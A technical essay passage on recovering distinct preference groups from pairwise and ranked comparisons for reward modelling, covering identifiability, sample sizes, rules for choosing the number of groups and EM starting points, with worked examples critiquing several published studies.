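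Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the equations as polynomials and used algebra software to solve them for one specific population with five answers. They found only two solutions, the true groups and the same groups with their labels swapped. They then proved that the same is true of almost all other populations. For K groups, the same count requires at least 2K + 1 answers, but their proof covers only K = 2. Many questions about such mixtures are still open, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026).

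Populations with exactly opposite groups are among the exceptions. With five answers, the majority's four reward gaps determine the minority's four, so these populations form a five-dimensional subset of a nine-dimensional space. Zhang and colleagues give another example, which compares two populations. In the first, half the people rate answers 1 and 2 above all the others and half rate both below. In the second, half rate answer 1 above the others and answer 2 below, and half do the reverse. In both populations, people split evenly on every pair of answers, so the data don't even show whether people who like answer 1 also like answer 2.

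The cancelling argument shows why a slight departure from exact opposition is enough to make the groups identifiable. Suppose the answers vary enough to determine f(φ) − f(−φ) for every taste φ. If no two groups are exact opposites and no group is indifferent, nothing cancels, so the positive differences add up to 100 per cent of the population and nobody's taste is left undetermined. For the hundred judges, they add up to only 60 per cent, and the other 40 per cent could be any mixture of tastes that cancels out.

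The counterexample from Chidambaram and colleagues is an exception when there are a few distinct groups, so they go too far in concluding from it that two-way comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences. Their conclusion fits better if tastes vary continuously. When tastes follow a bell curve with an average close to zero, almost every taste has its opposite somewhere in the population, so cancelling is the norm. People who don't care about a feature also cause problems, because a taste of zero is its own opposite.

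### What a third answer adds

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. Each answer gets a weight w = exp(r), where r is its reward. A person picks the best answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. For three answers,

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × w₂/(w₂ + w₃).

A three-way comparison is the first of these steps, because it records only the favourite.

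If half the people in a population like long answers and half like short ones, with the same strength of preference as the hundred judges, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Three-way comparisons give a different result from random choice. The weights of the long, medium and short answers are 9, 3 and 1 for the first half and 1, 3 and 9 for the second, so the long and short answers each win 38 per cent of the time and the medium one wins 23 per cent. If everyone chose at random, each would win a third of the time. The medium answer wins half its pairs because one half of the population likes it better than the alternative, but when all three are available, everyone has an answer they like better.

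The same holds for the other populations that two-way comparisons left indistinguishable:

| Favourite of three | 80 like long, 20 like short | 60 like long, 40 don't care |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 27.2% |
| Short | 20.0% | 17.9% |

Economists have used models of this kind for decades to study how people choose between products. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, prove that such choices determine the whole distribution of tastes, without any assumption about the number of groups. Given unlimited people, one three-way comparison from each is enough. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem with four conditions:

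- People choose among at least three options.
- Very extreme tastes are rare. The normal distribution satisfies this, and so does any finite number of groups.
- The features of each option vary freely in every direction around a point where all options are alike. The range of variation can be tiny.
- People's tastes are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see.

The third condition fails in the earlier example of a chatbot that offers only secular replies to someone struggling with a loss. The fourth is doubtful when people write their own prompts. The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other reward models.

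Without continuously varying features, a third answer may not be enough to recover the groups. Zhao and Xia show that, for a fixed list of answers, choices among two and among three do not strictly identify two groups. In the example of the reply that mentions faith, there are three unknowns, but the two-way and three-way comparisons provide only one number each. Choices among four provide the third number, and Zhao and Xia prove that choices among two, three and four together strictly identify two groups. Zhang and colleagues show that, if exceptions are allowed, three-way comparisons over four or more answers are enough for two groups. In Fox and colleagues' setting, a developer could slightly vary how much the reply says about faith and would observe a curve instead of two or three numbers.

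Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that even complete rankings of 2K − 1 or fewer answers are not enough to identify K groups in every case. Two groups therefore need at least four answers, and four are enough. With m ≥ 6 answers, the groups are generically identifiable, meaning identifiable except for a negligible set of parameter values, if K is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, which allows two groups with six answers, six with eight, and 24 with ten.

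These limits cast doubt on Gormley and Murphy's analysis of Irish elections, which fitted four voting blocs to ballots with five candidates. Strict identifiability would need at least eight candidates, and the theorem that allows exceptions applies only with six or more. Zhao and colleagues point out that a different set of blocs might explain the ballots equally well. They don't show that one exists, but argue that anyone who interprets such blocs should check.

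All the results for three or more answers also depend on the formula for choices within a group, which implies that adding an answer never changes the relative odds of the others. Fang and colleagues note that critics find this too restrictive. The standard objection is the red bus/blue bus paradox. Suppose everyone is equally likely to choose a joke or a serious reply, and a developer adds a second, almost identical serious reply. People will probably still choose the joke half the time and each serious reply a quarter of the time. A mixture model would explain these figures by two opposed groups, one that always chooses the joke and one that never does. Under both explanations, choices between any two of the replies split evenly. Near-duplicates are common when one model writes all the answers, so three-way data can suggest groups that don't exist.

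### Several comparisons from the same person

Linking each person's comparisons also prevents opposite tastes from cancelling out, because it shows how consistently people choose. The probability that one person makes two given choices contains the product of two odd functions of that person's tastes. This product is even, so people with opposite tastes contribute equally to it.

How many comparisons each person must make depends on what the developer assumes. Suppose everyone judges m similar pairs, and the developer records what share of people chose the long answer 0, 1, …, m times. These shares add up to one, so they give m independent equations. K groups have 2K − 1 unknowns, which are the K choice probabilities and K − 1 of the group shares. Each person must therefore make at least three comparisons for two groups and seven for four. More varied pairs would give more equations.

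Chidambaram and colleagues consider a developer who assumes no groups at all and wants to recover each person's taste vector separately. If the choice probabilities are known, every comparison gives one linear equation,

φ · Δ = log[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the person's probability of choosing answer 1. A taste vector with 4,096 entries therefore requires 4,096 comparisons that differ in independent ways. The median participant in Community Alignment, a large dataset with linked judgements, made 67. The true requirement is even higher, since a single choice shows which answer won but not the value of p. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that this route is impractical for rich reward models, because the number of comparisons per person must grow with the number of parameters.

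This doesn't rule out finding groups from linked two-way comparisons. A mixture model estimates each group's reward function from all its members' comparisons, so each person only has to supply enough comparisons to show which group they belong to. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on this in their own experiment with survey opinions, where each simulated user made only 32 comparisons.

### How much data it takes

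The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, so that the developer knows every choice probability exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate these probabilities from limited data. A population can easily fall close to one of the measure-zero exceptions, even though it has no chance of falling exactly on one, and telling it apart from another population may then take an enormous amount of data.

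Suppose the twenty who like short answers feel four-fifths as strongly about length as the eighty who like long ones. The two groups are no longer exact opposites, so two-way comparisons identify them if the answers vary enough in length. Suppose there is also a very long answer, which exceeds the long one by as much as the long one exceeds the medium one. The table compares this population with one in which nobody prefers short answers, 61 per cent like long answers slightly more strongly than the eighty do, and 39 per cent don't care about length. The last column estimates how many people are needed for the difference to reach two standard errors.

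| What the data record | With the minority | Without it | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chosen over medium | 65.9% | 65.9% | No number is enough |
| Long chosen over short | 74.9% | 74.9% | No number is enough |
| Very long chosen over short | 78.5% | 78.6% | About 750,000 |
| Medium chosen from long, medium and short | 23.7% | 26.6% | About 900 |
| Long chosen over short twice by the same person | 65.2% | 60.2% | About 360 |

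The estimates are optimistic because they apply to a developer who has only these two populations to choose between. Still, asking for a favourite among three, or asking the same person twice, reduces the number of people needed by a factor of several hundred or more. Chidambaram and colleagues' advice to offer three answers is therefore sound for nearly opposed groups, even though their theoretical claim about two-way comparisons is too strong.

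Adding a third answer to a comparison helps to recover what the groups want, but it doesn't necessarily help to identify which group a particular person belongs to. In the population split equally between people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones, a developer who knew both groups' rewards could assign 90 per cent of people correctly from one choice between a long and a short answer. If the comparison also included a medium answer, the developer could assign 81 per cent correctly, because people who choose the medium answer could belong to either group.

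### A test with opposed personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of three-way comparisons on simulated people. They used 990 short phrases that describe behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. They then defined three personalities by how much each values the five traits, in the order openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism:

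- Personality 1, with 30 per cent of users: (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5)
- Personality 2, also with 30 per cent: (−3, 0, −2, 0, 2.5), the exact opposite of personality 1
- Personality 3, with 40 per cent: (0, 2, 0, 2, 0)

Each user saw two or three phrases and chose the one that suited their personality best, following the Bradley-Terry model or its three-way version. Each user made only one choice, so there were no linked comparisons to help recover the groups. The table gives the accuracy of the trained language models' implied rewards for each personality.

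| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way comparisons | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two-way comparisons | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Pooled DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The pooled results fit the cancelling argument. Personalities 1 and 2 have equal shares, so their preferences cancel in two-way data, and the 60 per cent of people in these two groups look indifferent. Only personality 3's preferences show up in the data. The pooled model predicts that group's choices fairly well but does little better than chance on the other two. EM-DPO with two-way comparisons performs about the same.

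Three-way comparisons raise EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 points for personality 1 and 3.4 points for personality 2. With them, EM-DPO closes only about a quarter of the gap between pooled DPO and the models trained with true labels. For personality 3, pooled DPO is more accurate than either version of EM-DPO, although Chidambaram and colleagues write that EM-DPO with three-way comparisons performs best on both margins and accuracy.

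The gains are also uncertain. If each figure was computed from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, the average gain for the two opposed personalities is less than two standard errors from zero. Some of that gain may also be unrelated to identifiability, because choosing a favourite among three phrases reveals two preferences, while choosing between two reveals only one. Cluster DPO, which groups users by the content of their choices, also gained about 1.5 points for each opposed personality from three-way data. A fairer test would have given the two-way version more users to offset the extra information in three-way comparisons.

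The theorem by Fox and colleagues guarantees recovery only with an unlimited number of people and doesn't cover whether EM will find the solution, so the large remaining gap doesn't contradict it. The models with true labels had a large amount of labelled data, while EM-DPO had to infer each user's group from a single choice. In the previous section's worked example, EM moved slowly towards the true groups even with four comparisons per person, so the five rounds listed in the settings were probably too few with only one.

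## How many groups should one look for?

A developer has to choose K, the number of groups, before running expectation-maximisation (EM). Likelihood alone isn't enough to choose K, because the highest possible likelihood never falls as K grows. A model with one more group can always match the smaller model by giving two groups the same rewards. Rules for choosing K therefore weigh fit against another criterion, and most of them make small groups hard to find.

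### Too few groups, or too many

If K is too small, a minority ends up in the same group as the people it most resembles. Suppose the hundred judges also choose between replies that mention faith and secular ones. The eighty who like long answers have no preference. Of the twenty who like short answers, five choose the reply that mentions faith 90 per cent of the time, and the other fifteen choose it 10 per cent of the time. With K = 2, EM will probably split the judges by length preference, because most of their disagreement is about length, and put the five in the same group as the fifteen.

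Their joint group chooses the reply that mentions faith 30 per cent of the time. Among all hundred judges the figure is 46 per cent, because the other eighty choose at random. The five are therefore worse off on this question with two groups than with pooled training, since most of their group disagrees with them.

If K is too large, the extra groups tend to come from the majority. Among people who each choose the first answer with probability 0.8, about 11 per cent will choose it every time in ten comparisons, and about 12 per cent will choose it six times or fewer. An extra group can form around these chance differences. Each split also leaves fewer comparisons for each group's model. Fifty people who make ten comparisons each supply 500 in total, which is only five per pair if they are spread over 100 pairs of answers.

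### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a fixed price for every parameter. The developer picks the K with the highest value of

log-likelihood − (d/2) log n,

where d is the number of parameters in the whole mixture and n is the number of people. Statisticians often multiply this by −2 and look for the lowest value.

Suppose 1,000 people make ten comparisons each. In every pair, 95 per cent of people choose the first answer with probability 0.8, and 5 per cent choose it with probability 0.2. A model with a single group predicts the first answer 77 per cent of the time, which gives an average log-likelihood of −5,393. If the developer knew everyone's group, fitting a separate model to each group would raise this by 389, to −5,004. Not knowing the groups reduces that gain by at most the entropy of the labels, which is 199 here, so adding a second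 group raises the log-likelihood by between 190 and 389 on average. The actual average increase is about 208. All of it comes from the fifty minority members, who contribute about 4.5 each, while the fit for each majority member gets worse by 0.02.

A second group adds its own parameters and one more for the group's share. With 20 parameters per group, the added penalty is (21/2) × log 1,000, or about 73. With 150, it is about 522.

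| Parameters per group | Penalty for a second group | Gain in log-likelihood | Groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 | About 208 | 2 |
| 150 | 522 | About 208 | 1 |
| 4,096 | About 14,150 | At most 5,393 | 1 |
| 7 billion | About 24 billion | At most 5,393 | 1 |

The same fifty people count as a group in the first row but not in the second, although their choices are equally distinct in both. Extra parameters also fit noise, which adds about half a unit each to the gain, but another 75 units would not be enough for the minority in the second row to count as a group. With about 2,900 people it would, because the gain grows in proportion to the number of people and the penalty only with its logarithm. Some analysts might use the number of comparisons as n, which raises the penalties to 97 and 695.

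BIC's penalty for adding a group is the same whatever the group's size, but a small group has fewer members whose feedback can offset it. With 20 parameters and 1,000 people, the smallest minority that BIC keeps in this example is about 2 per cent. A minority of 1 per cent adds only about 33 to the log-likelihood. If half of the majority chose the first answer with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.7, splitting the majority would add about 70. With K = 2, EM would then reach the highest likelihood by dividing the majority and leaving the minority inside one of the halves.

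BIC also does not measure how much a minority would lose from pooling. Suppose the reward model has a separate parameter for each of 100 pairs of answers. The penalty for a second group is then about 349, so BIC rejects it. The pooled model orders every pair wrongly for the minority, whereas a model fitted only to the minority's fifty members, with five comparisons per pair, would order about 94 per cent correctly.

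### Reward models with billions of parameters

The last two rows of the table apply the formula to models of realistic size. The log-likelihood in this example can rise by at most 5,393, because it can't exceed zero, and the formula requires a far larger increase to justify adding even a single output layer with 4,096 weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, justifying a second group would take at least 35 billion comparisons, while the Community Alignment dataset has 233,319.

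Applied literally, BIC would therefore always choose K = 1 for language models, whatever people's preferences are, so its choice is not evidence about whether groups exist. BIC approximates the probability of the data, averaged over all plausible parameter values, and this approximation needs many observations per parameter. The parameter count also overstates how freely a fine-tuned model can change, because a short training run moves it only a little from the trained model it starts from.

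A developer could instead choose K with a small model that describes answers by 20 features, such as length and tone, and then train a large model for each group. But whatever the value of K, this method cannot find a minority that differs from the majority only in a feature missing from the list.

### Other rules for choosing K

Held-out likelihood does not require counting parameters. The developer fits the groups to some people's comparisons and checks how probable the fitted model makes other people's comparisons. This works for models of any size, but the developer has to score all of a person's comparisons together. If the developer scores each comparison separately, the two-group model in the example gives the first answer a probability of 77 per cent, the same as the pooled model, and the second group appears useless.

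Small groups can also be missing from the test. Among 200 held-out people, a minority of 1 per cent has two members on average and a 13 per cent chance of having none. If it has none, a model for the minority can only lower the score. Repeating the test with different people held out reduces this risk.

The integrated classification likelihood (ICL) subtracts a further penalty from BIC, equal to the total entropy of the membership probabilities, so it favours groups whose members the developer can identify with confidence. In the example with 20 parameters, the entropy is only about 17, and ICL still accepts the minority as a group. But if each person makes four comparisons instead of ten, every 1,000 people add 33 to the log-likelihood and 76 to the entropy. ICL then rejects the minority however many people take part, whereas BIC accepts it from about 2,500 people. ICL is sensible for sorting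 individuals, but it misses minorities that the data could reveal in aggregate.

The silhouette score needs only distances between people. If a is someone's average distance to the others in their cluster and b is their average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, their score is (b − a)/max(a, b). Scores are close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, so the developer chooses the K with the highest average score. The score is undefined for K = 1, so it can't show that there are no groups.

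The average silhouette can also be higher when a small group is merged with a large one nearby. In a hypothetical example, 60 people lie around 0 on a scale of taste, 35 around 10 and 5 around 13, and members of the same group are 1 apart on average. Merging the five with the 35 gives an average silhouette of 0.89. Separating them gives 0.81, because the 35 are now close to another cluster and their average score falls from 0.87 to 0.67.

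Another approach is to cluster many random subsets of the people and choose a K for which the same people keep ending up together. When a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population, more than 90 per cent of all pairs of people consist of two majority members, so overall agreement can be high even if the minority is split up. Measuring stability separately for each cluster would correct this. Unstable results are also hard to interpret because they can come from EM's starting point as well as from the choice of K.

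Nonparametric priors let K vary with the data. The best known is the Dirichlet process, in which each new person joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant c. With c = 1, the expected number of groups is about 7.5 among 1,000 people and 9.8 among 10,000, and most of them are tiny. This allows for small minorities, but the expected number keeps growing as more people are added, even if the population has only two groups, so some of the small groups may be spurious. The developer still has to choose c, and averaging over each new group's unknown parameters imposes much the same penalty that BIC approximates.

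### How researchers have chosen K

Chidambaram and colleagues used validation data from each true group to choose K, the number of groups, for EM-DPO, which trains one language model per group. On both of their datasets, accuracy showed no trend as K changed, and the reward margin either peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it. They therefore used four groups for both datasets, which matches the four countries in the survey data but not the three personalities in the other dataset.

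Margins are a weak basis for choosing the number of groups, K, because the researchers scored each true group by its best model, which favours a larger K. Accuracy stayed flat as K grew, which suggests that extra groups did little to improve the ordering of answers.

Chidambaram and colleagues point out that K = 4 was best whichever true group supplied the validation data, so the makeup of those data didn't matter. That helps a developer whose validation data come from only some of the groups. In practice, the researchers suggest collecting many comparisons from a small, diverse set of users. But an unnoticed minority could easily be absent from such a set, and the best K for that minority might be different.

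A surplus group can affect later steps too. After clustering, Chidambaram and colleagues trained a single model to limit the loss of whichever group loses most. In the personality experiment, they used four estimated groups although only three existed, so an artificial group could have determined the result.

Researchers who study disagreement about labels face the same choice. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) grouped people who had judged whether tweets were sexist, so the data are yes-or-no labels rather than comparisons between two answers. The 348 annotators of English tweets and 390 annotators of Spanish tweets labelled about 57 tweets each. The researchers described each person by how often they answered yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their answers were split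 between yes and no. They then ran k-means, a standard clustering method, separately for each language and trained one language model per cluster.

For English, the silhouette score was highest at K = 3, at 0.43. The three clusters had 75, 224 and 49 members, who on average answered yes 22, 44 and 64 per cent of the time, respectively. For Spanish, the score was highest at K = 2, but the researchers chose three clusters.

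| Spanish clusters | Silhouette | Average distance from the cluster's mean yes rate | Smallest gap between neighbouring means | Smallest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.465 | 0.099 | 0.188 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.349 | 0.059 | 0.204 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 14% |

Three clusters had the lowest silhouette in the table, but there are good reasons for choosing them. With K = 2, one cluster contained people who answered yes anywhere from 7 to 89 per cent of the time, and a single model would have had to represent them all. The silhouette didn't reflect this, partly because one of the three features is the same for someone who says yes 20 per cent of the time and someone who says it 80 per cent of the time. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed the yes rate, the best silhouette rose to 0.50 for English and 0.60 for Spanish, even though the remaining features couldn't separate people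 who lean towards yes from people who lean towards no.

Their other reasons work against small groups. They favoured K = 3 partly because every cluster held at least 17 per cent of annotators, and they described the five-cluster solution, whose smallest cluster held 3 per cent, or about 12 people, as fragmented. We can't tell from its size alone whether that cluster was an accident of the data or a real minority. The researchers also wanted the Spanish system to match the English one, which is a matter of convenience.

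Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped annotators by how often they agreed in 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They set K to the smallest number of annotators who had labelled any one text, rather than fitting it to the data. They preferred odd numbers to avoid ties when the clusters voted. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset with 11 annotators and at least three per text, this gave clusters of three, three and five people.

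Under this rule, K depends on how the dataset's creators organised the labelling. If they had hired six annotators per text instead of three, K would have doubled without any change in people's views. Belay and colleagues argue that the rule ensures that every text has labels from at least one cluster, but any K does that, since every annotator belongs to some cluster. The rule doesn't ensure that every text has labels from all clusters. In the English sexism data, with six annotators per tweet and three clusters, only 30 per cent of tweets had labels from all three.

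Aouad and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF's clustering algorithm on simulated personas and got the best result with two groups (K = 2). They measured the angle between the estimated and the true average taste vector. The angle was about 63 degrees for the pooled estimate and 41 degrees for their own method, and the two-group result fell between them.

Their suggestion that the larger values of K left too little data per group fits the size of the experiment, which had 20,000 comparisons in total. Every group's taste vector has 2,880 entries, so each of two equal groups would have about 3.5 comparisons per entry, and each of five would have about 1.4. They also quote results for 200,000 comparisons, where the shortage would be less severe.

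Another, simpler cause may be that the code gave every group equal weight. In the text, Aouad and colleagues weight each group's vector by its number of users when they compute the average, but their printed algorithm returns the plain average. If the code did the same, a tiny group would count as much as a large one, and every poorly fitted extra group would make the estimate less accurate. The experiment measured only the population average, so it doesn't show which K would have served a small group best.

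### If preferences are continuous

All these rules assume there is a true K, but people's preferences may not fall into groups at all. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but they defend using a few types because this is a standard approximation in other fields, and because a few types are easier to interpret and to estimate from limited data. On this view, no K is correct, and a developer should judge the groups by how useful they are.

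The clusters in the sexism study look like such an approximation, because they are ordered by how often people answer yes and the ranges of neighbouring clusters overlap. K = 3 was chosen for Spanish because it brought people closer to their cluster's average, so the number of clusters was already being judged by how useful it was.

Continuous preferences also change what the chosen number of groups, K, means. If tastes are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, people are an average of 0.25 from the centre of their group when there is one group, 0.125 when there are two, 0.083 with three and 0.063 with four. Each extra group reduces this distance, though by less than the one before. With BIC, the chosen K would therefore keep rising as more people took part, because the better fit from a finer division would eventually outweigh the penalty for its extra parameters. K then measures how finely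 the data can describe people, so two developers with different amounts of data could correctly choose different values for the same population.

On a continuous scale, the minority is the people near the ends, and the average distance from a group's centre understates how far they are from theirs. With four equal groups on the even scale, someone at either end is 0.125 from the centre of their group, twice the average distance. When tastes follow a bell curve, the few people in the tails can be much further away. Models that place each person on a continuous scale don't divide the population into groups, but they need enough data about each person to place them.

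A developer who keeps the groups and wants to protect such people could hold out some of each person's comparisons, count how many people even the best-fitting group predicts badly, and compare that count with the number expected by chance. With ten comparisons each, about 31 of the 950 majority members in the BIC example would choose the first answer five times or fewer, even though their group's model describes them perfectly.

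## How does the starting point change the groups that are found?

Expectation-maximisation (EM) can find different groups in the same data, depending on the models it starts with. No round of EM lowers the likelihood, so it can't pass through a worse fit to reach a better one. The likelihood of a mixture has peaks that differ only in how the groups are numbered, but it usually also has lower peaks that describe different groups. A minority that has its own model at one peak may have none at another.

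### Identical copies never separate

Suppose all K models start as identical copies. They all assign the same probability to a person's choices, so those choices cancel out of the formula for membership probabilities. If the groups have equal shares, everyone belongs to every group with probability 1/K. All the models then train on the same comparisons with the same weights, so they receive the same update and stay identical. Unequal shares don't help, because each model still weights everyone's comparisons equally, and an exact M-step turns every copy into the pooled model.

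The pseudocode for EM-DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues starts this way, with K copies of the reference model that each have a share of 1/K. The implied rewards of every copy are zero at first, so each copy gives either answer in a pair a probability of one half. Run as written, the algorithm would return K copies of the pooled DPO model. But in their discussion of limitations, they explain that they started from the assignments of K-means, which groups people by their distance from K centres. Presumably each copy first trained on its own cluster, which would make the copies differ before the first E-step.

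Random training batches can also separate the copies if each copy sees the comparisons in a different order, but the first differences are then tiny and accidental. In the example below, they would grow at most about threefold per round, so a difference of one thousandth would need about six rounds to matter.

### Two starts on the same ten people

Suppose ten people each judge ten pairs of answers that differ only in length and five pairs in which only one answer contains a joke.

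| People | Long answers chosen, out of 10 | Jokes chosen, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 who like long answers and jokes | 8 | 4 |
| 4 who like long, serious answers | 8 | 1 |
| 2 who like short answers and jokes | 2 | 4 |

A developer uses EM to look for two groups. The first run starts from the guess that the groups are equal in size and do not differ over jokes, but that group 1 chooses the long answer 60 per cent of the time and group 2 chooses it 40 per cent of the time. For someone who chose eight long answers and two short ones, the odds of belonging to group 1 are then 1.5⁸/1.5² = 11.4 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. The two people who like short answers each have the same probability of belonging to group 2.

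In the M-step, group 2 receives a total weight of 8 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.92 = 2.5 people, or a 25 per cent share. Its new probability of choosing the long answer is the weighted average (0.65 × 0.8 + 1.84 × 0.2)/2.5, or about 36 per cent.

The second run instead starts with groups that differ over jokes but not over length. Group 1 chooses jokes 60 per cent of the time and group 2 chooses them 40 per cent of the time.

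| | Share of group 2 | Group 1 chooses long / jokes | Group 2 chooses long / jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, start | 50% | 60% / 50% | 40% / 50% |
| After 1 round | 25% | 79% / 51% | 36% / 72% |
| After 2 rounds | 20% | 80% / 50% | 22% / 80% |
| After 3 rounds | 20% | 80% / 50% | 20% / 80% |
| Second run, start | 50% | 50% / 60% | 50% / 40% |
| After 1 round | 45% | 63% / 70% | 74% / 38% |
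| After 2 rounds | 46% | 58% / 77% | 80% / 31% |
| After 3 rounds | 46% | 58% / 79% | 80% / 29% |
| Where it stops | 41% | 60% / 80% | 80% / 22% |

The first run puts the two people who like short answers in their own group. The second run splits the majority by whether they like jokes, and puts those two people with the four who like long answers and jokes. That group's model scores long answers higher, so whenever it compares a long answer with a short one, it ranks them in the wrong order for those two people.

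The log-likelihood is −87.8 for the first solution, −92.0 for the second and −97.0 for a single pooled group. The second run therefore improved on pooling but stopped at a lower peak than the first. More people wouldn't help, because EM would stop at the same peak with a thousand people in the same proportions.

### What theory guarantees

The example has only two models for three kinds of people, but such traps can exist even when K, the number of models, is right. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proves this for Gaussian mixtures, in which each group's data points scatter around a centre in a bell curve. The proof assumes favourable conditions, with unlimited data and well-separated groups of equal size.

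Their counterexample has two centres fairly close together and a third far away. EM can stop with one model halfway between the two close centres and the other two models on the distant one. Moving either of those two models away would at first make the fit worse. If the close centres are ten standard deviations apart, the average log-likelihood per data point is about 8 below its maximum, and moving the centres further apart can make this gap arbitrarily large.

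Jin and colleagues also studied a common random start, which uses K randomly drawn data points as the first centres. They constructed mixtures whose true centres form two distant halves, each made of two distant quarters, and so on. Fitted centres can't move from one half to the other, so the start has to place the right number in each half, then in each quarter. By their recursion, the chance of success is at most 50 per cent with four groups, 8 per cent with eight and about 0.1 per cent with 16. The number of restarts needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of groups. They designed these mixtures to be difficult, and others may need far fewer restarts.

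In some settings, EM provably works if it starts close enough to the truth. Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, consider two equally large Gaussian groups with centres at θ and −θ. If the centres are far enough apart relative to the noise and the first guess is within a quarter of θ's length from θ, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until only sampling error remains. They prove a similar result for two groups that follow opposite linear regressions, but the first guess must be within 1/32 of θ's length from θ. With unlimited data, the error in this case at least halves each round.

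These conditions are hard to meet when there are many parameters. In high dimensions, a random guess of the right length is almost perpendicular to θ, so its distance from θ is about 1.4 times θ's length. The theorems therefore apply only if the developer already has a good estimate.

For two groups, estimating the shares can make the start matter much less. *Benefits of over-parameterization with EM* (Xu, Hsu and Maleki, 2018) again considers Gaussian groups at θ and −θ, but with unequal shares. If the developer knows the shares and holds them fixed, EM can start with the larger share attached to the wrong group. EM then assigns that group too many data points from the other side, which pull its centre towards the middle, and EM may stop with the centre in the wrong place. If EM also estimates the shares, it can correct them. Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and equal starting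 shares, EM then finds the true centres and shares from almost every starting value of θ. Their simulations suggest a similar benefit for other Gaussian mixtures.

The over-parameterisation in their title refers to these redundant shares, not to extra groups. Jin and colleagues cite Dasgupta and Schulman's work on extra groups, which fitted more Gaussian centres than necessary, removed the surplus and recovered well-separated groups in two rounds of EM. With preference data, a developer using this method could remove a small group along with the surplus.

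Little of this theory carries over to models of choice. The argument about identical copies holds for any mixture, as does the guarantee that exact EM steps never lower the likelihood. The other theorems above cover Gaussian mixtures or regressions with continuous outcomes. For mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) shows that EM converges to the true parameters if the model is correct, the signal is strong and the start is close enough. The paper also warns that two EM-type algorithms that replace the likelihood with a substitute may miss the likelihood's maximum even from a good start. No theorem here specifies how close the start must be when neural networks make the predictions.

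### Why a bad start can hurt a small group more

A small group is less likely to start with its own model. If the developer picks two people at random and fits one starting model to each, each group can start with its own model only if exactly one of the two belongs to the minority.

| Minority's share | Chance that exactly one of the two belongs to it | Starts needed for a 95% chance of at least one such pair |
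|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 8 |
| 5% | 9.5% | About 30 |
| 1% | 2% | About 150 |

The chance that at least one model starts from a member of a 5 per cent minority rises from about 10 per cent with two starting models to about 40 per cent with ten.

Keeping the run with the highest likelihood doesn't always help either. It would find the minority in the example of the ten people, but as in the earlier BIC example, splitting the majority can give the highest likelihood with K = 2. If only 5 people in 100 like short answers and jokes, and the other 95 are evenly divided over jokes, splitting the majority gives a log-likelihood about 7 units higher than finding the five. More restarts with K = 2 then make it more likely that the best run leaves the minority without a model. A larger K might solve this.

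In some mixtures, unequal shares make a bad start less harmful. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples with fixed shares, the wrong solution exists only if the larger group has less than about 77 per cent of the population. Above that, the majority's data pull both centres to the right places. However, the majority in that example has no subgroups that a model could fit instead of the minority.

### Which starts do researchers use?

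Chidambaram and colleagues describe their use of K-means in detail only for their Cluster DPO baseline, where they averaged the embeddings of each user's chosen answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content. If they also started EM-DPO this way, the first groups may have partly reflected topics. The simulated users in their survey experiment answered different random questions, so two users with the same opinions could have quite different averages. Subtracting the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's embedding would remove much of the topic.

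K-means can also start EM at the wrong peak. If the developer describes each of the ten people by the percentage of times they chose long answers and the percentage of times they chose jokes, K-means puts the four who like serious answers in one cluster and everyone else in the other. It weights both percentages equally, although the one for length is based on twice as many comparisons. EM started from these clusters stays at the lower peak.

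Aouad and colleagues started each group in MaxMin-RLHF's clustering algorithm from the pooled estimate plus its own random noise. The noise keeps the groups from starting out identical, but it contains no information about how people differ. In their space of 2,880 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any particular difference in taste is typically about 0.02, so the first assignments are close to random. The algorithm then fits thousands of parameters to each group. Each group's model partly fits its own members' chance choices, which may keep people in the groups where the noise first put them. This could be one cause of the poor solutions that Aouad and colleagues suspect for three and five groups.

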